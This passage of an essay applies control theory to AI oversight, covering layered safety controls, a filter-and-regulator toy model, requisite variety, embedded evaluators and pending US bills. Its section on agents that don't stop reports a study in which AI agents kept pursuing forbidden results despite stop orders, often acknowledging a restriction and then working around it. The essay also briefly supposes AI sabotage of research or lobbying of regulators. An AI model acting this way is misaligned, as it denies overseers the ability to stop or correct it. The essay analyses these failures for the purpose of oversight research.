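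| 5. Training process | Errors on training and test data | Change the data or the objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity or accuracy scores | Filter an answer or refer it to a person |
| 7. Interpretability | How faithfully an explanation reflects the model | Edit or steer the model's internals |
| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings, results of simulated attacks | Retrain on human feedback |
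| 9. Multi-agent and social | Cooperation and conflict between agents | Change incentives or communication rules |
| 10. Societal impact | Incidents, jobs, public trust | Laws and audits |

Changes at a low layer affect the layers above it, and a harm that appears at the top may need a correction much lower down. A regulator who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can't edit its weights, so the company has to carry out an order from layer 10 by changing the training data at layer 5. Perrier wants each layer to come with a guarantee, such as a bound on its errors, that designers of the next layer can rely on. Nobody has such a guarantee for most of the upper layers, so for now the stack is mainly a checklist.

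### Perrier's two-layer model

Perrier shows how the mathematics might work with a toy model of layers 5 and 6. A developer adjusts a model's weights, but sees only a safety score that depends on them. Random noise disturbs both the training and the score. The printed control rule pushes the weights towards zero instead of towards their target, so the version below uses a single weight and measures its distance *x* from the target:

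x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t) + training noise

y(t) = x(t) + measurement noise

Here *u* is the correction and *y* is the score's distance from its own target. A *Kalman filter* estimates *x* by combining a prediction with each new score, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. A linear-quadratic regulator, the controller behind A-LQR, then chooses the correction. The *separation principle*, a theorem that applies to models like this, lets a developer design the filter and the regulator separately and still get the lowest average cost.

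Suppose the training noise has a variance of 1, the measurement noise has a variance of 2, and squared correction is weighted twice as heavily as squared deviation. The filter then corrects its prediction by half the difference between each score and its predicted value, and the regulator removes half of the estimated deviation. As in Perrier's formula, each score arrives too late to affect the current correction and changes only the next estimate. The table leaves out the noise and starts with a deviation of 8 that the developer doesn't know about.

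| Step | Actual deviation | Estimate | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

The loop works well because the developer knows exactly what a correction does. Suppose it really has *m* times the expected effect. The filter doesn't know this, so its next estimate is still the old one, minus the expected effect of the correction, plus half of the gap between the score and the old estimate. The expected effect is also half of the old estimate, so the old estimate cancels out. Whatever *m* is, each new estimate is half of the previous actual deviation, which gives

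x(t+1) = x(t) − (m/4)·x(t−1)

This is the same loop as the thermostat with a late reading, and it is stable only if *m* is between 0 and 4. At *m* = 5, the swings grow by about 12% per step. In a real network, the effect of an update depends on all the other weights, so a developer can't assume that *m* stays constant between updates.

The model also becomes much harder to observe with more than one weight. If the score is the sum of two weights, errors of 3 and −3 give the same score as no errors at all. Training noise keeps changing the difference between the weights, and this difference can't be worked out from the score. If the noise has a variance of 1 per weight at each step, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 14 after 100 steps, and it keeps growing. The steady estimate that Perrier's formula uses therefore doesn't exist when there are several weights and all of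 them have noise. The score could stay on target while the model drifted a long way in directions that the score doesn't measure.

Finally, the target is one number. Perrier's example keeps a toxicity score below a threshold, but the formula, like A-LQR's, would also correct a model that is less toxic than required. Honesty, fairness and caution would each need a separate score, and someone would have to decide how to trade them off.

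Perrier considers the objection that AI systems are too complex for control theory, and replies that the field has tools for uncertain and only partly known systems and that even rough models can give useful bounds. This is true of aircraft, where engineers can measure how wrong their models are, but those measurements are mostly missing for language models. Perrier also considers the objection that any formal objective invites reward hacking, and replies that every method based on optimisation has this problem. The comparison is fair but leaves the problem unsolved.

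### Agents that don't stop

A company's leaders also need to know that an order to stop will take effect. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, define *controllability* as the ability of a running AI system to be reliably stopped, overridden, redirected or restricted, while it works normally the rest of the time. This differs from the engineers' sense of the word, which concerns the states that a system's actuators can reach. Li and colleagues set five requirements:

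- *Authority*: orders from higher up override the task.
- *Interruptibility*: a stop order works in time.
- *Runtime enforceability*: the limits bind the system while it runs, instead of only shaping its training.
- *Persistence*: the system can't forget or work around an order later.
- *Auditability*: people can check afterwards what happened.

Agents running on GPT-5.2 received 900 high-risk tasks, each with a condition such as a restriction or an order to stop. The agents continued towards the forbidden result in 63% of cases. Adding publicly available safeguards lowered this only to 58% or 59%, depending on the set of safeguards. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then carried on by another route.

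The result is limited evidence about whether operators can stop an agent. The researchers built the tasks from prompts meant to provoke failures, so 63% doesn't estimate how often agents disobey in ordinary work. The conditions were part of the task's text, which an agent can ignore, whereas an operator can cut off an agent's access or shut down its process without its cooperation. The score also counts giving harmful help as a failure, so it combines whether a model refuses bad requests with whether it obeys a stop order. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that approves every action before it happens, but only as a design target that they did not build or test.

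They expect some critics to say that better-aligned models will obey. They reply that people need a working override most when alignment has failed. They also argue that, in high-risk work, losing control may be worse than the drawbacks of interruptions. Neither argument settles who should have authority over the override, which is little help if the company taking the risk controls it.

### Six disturbances and three responses

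A small example shows how the law of requisite variety, from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, limits an overseer. Suppose a system faces six possible disturbances and its overseer has three responses, A, B and C. Under any one response, the six disturbances lead to six different outcomes, numbered 1 to 6.

| Disturbance | Outcome with A | Outcome with B | Outcome with C |
|---|---|---|---|
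| First | **1** | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | **1** | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | **1** |
| Fourth | **2** | 5 | 3 |
| Fifth | 5 | **2** | 6 |
| Sixth | 6 | 6 | **2** |

The overseer can reach outcome 1 for three of the disturbances by using a different response to each. It cannot do so for a fourth, because each column contains every outcome only once. With three responses, the overseer can bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, so six disturbances result in at least two different outcomes.

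The overseer must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. If the only available reading sorts them into two groups of three, the overseer must give the same response to all three disturbances in a group, and they lead to three different outcomes. With only two groups to respond to, the overseer gains nothing from having a third response.

A small oversight team that watches thousands of AI agents has both problems. Hiring more people helps only if the team can then recognise more situations or respond in more ways. The team can also reduce the variety it faces, for example by limiting what the agents may do, or let software handle routine cases. The law doesn't rule out success for a small team that only has to prevent catastrophe, because that may take just one response, such as shutting everything down. But it gives no reason to expect that a few experts with a dashboard can steer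 a large system precisely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies gave outsiders a closer view in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

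In control terms, these evaluators are new sensors. The inspectors at Moerdijk saw mostly documents, whereas an evaluator inside a company may notice that staff skipped a test or cut a review short to meet a deadline. Redactions can still hide important information from everyone else, as they did when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of research speed. Because the companies agreed the terms themselves, they also influence what the evaluators can measure.

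A report has no effect until somebody acts on it. Inside the company, the leaders who would act on it are the same ones who want to release the model. An actuator that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill has to come from courts and governments.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication *Transformer* compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

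| Proposal | Distinctive powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations and the power to block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval depends on the regulator's ability to judge the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause to third parties, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Still a discussion draft, and most measures would take 18 months to start |

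The last entry for the MONITOR Act is an inference from the proposal's design. A regulator that can't detect faults will approve faulty models if approval is the default, and hold back safe ones if refusal is the default.

Leveson would prefer company managers to take responsibility for safety, with the government stepping in when they can't or won't. One reason is that standards can take years to write or change. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI by a former risk modeller at UK AISI that takes its title from Leveson's book, quotes both points and calls the conflict between them a dilemma. A company that released a new generation of models every six months would release three during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month start-up period, not counting any released before Congress passed it.

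The company can also influence its regulator, although a control diagram with the regulator at the top assumes that influence flows mostly downwards. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That is one commentator's reading, but such lobbying is common in any industry. The essay on Leveson's book adds that a capable AI system could act on every level above it, through propaganda, lobbying or sabotage of research. Automating research would also leave fewer employees in a position to object or to warn outsiders.

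### The case for slower rules

Delay is dangerous, and so is reacting strongly to old information. Suppose new rules take 18 months to take effect, and a regulator tightens them every three months while incidents stay high. It will tighten them six times before the first change takes effect. If one round would have been enough, companies face five more than they needed, and repealing a law can take as long as passing it. A regulator in this position does better to make one change and wait for the result.

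Waiting also helps a regulator distinguish real trends from bad luck. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, four per quarter on average. Chance alone will produce seven or more in about 11% of quarters, so a regulator that tightens the rules after every such quarter will overreact roughly once every two years. If it instead waits for a full year that averages at least seven incidents per quarter, or 28 in total, it will overreact in only 0.4% of years. This slower test would still detect a doubling of the true rate about 78% of the time, but only after a year of data.

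In that year, the higher rate would cause 16 extra incidents. That may be tolerable if each one is a bad answer that the company can correct, but not if one could be a catastrophe. The argument for patience therefore applies best to permanent rules about recoverable harm. An emergency order that blocks one model for a few weeks can be fast, because the regulator can lift it if the alarm was false.
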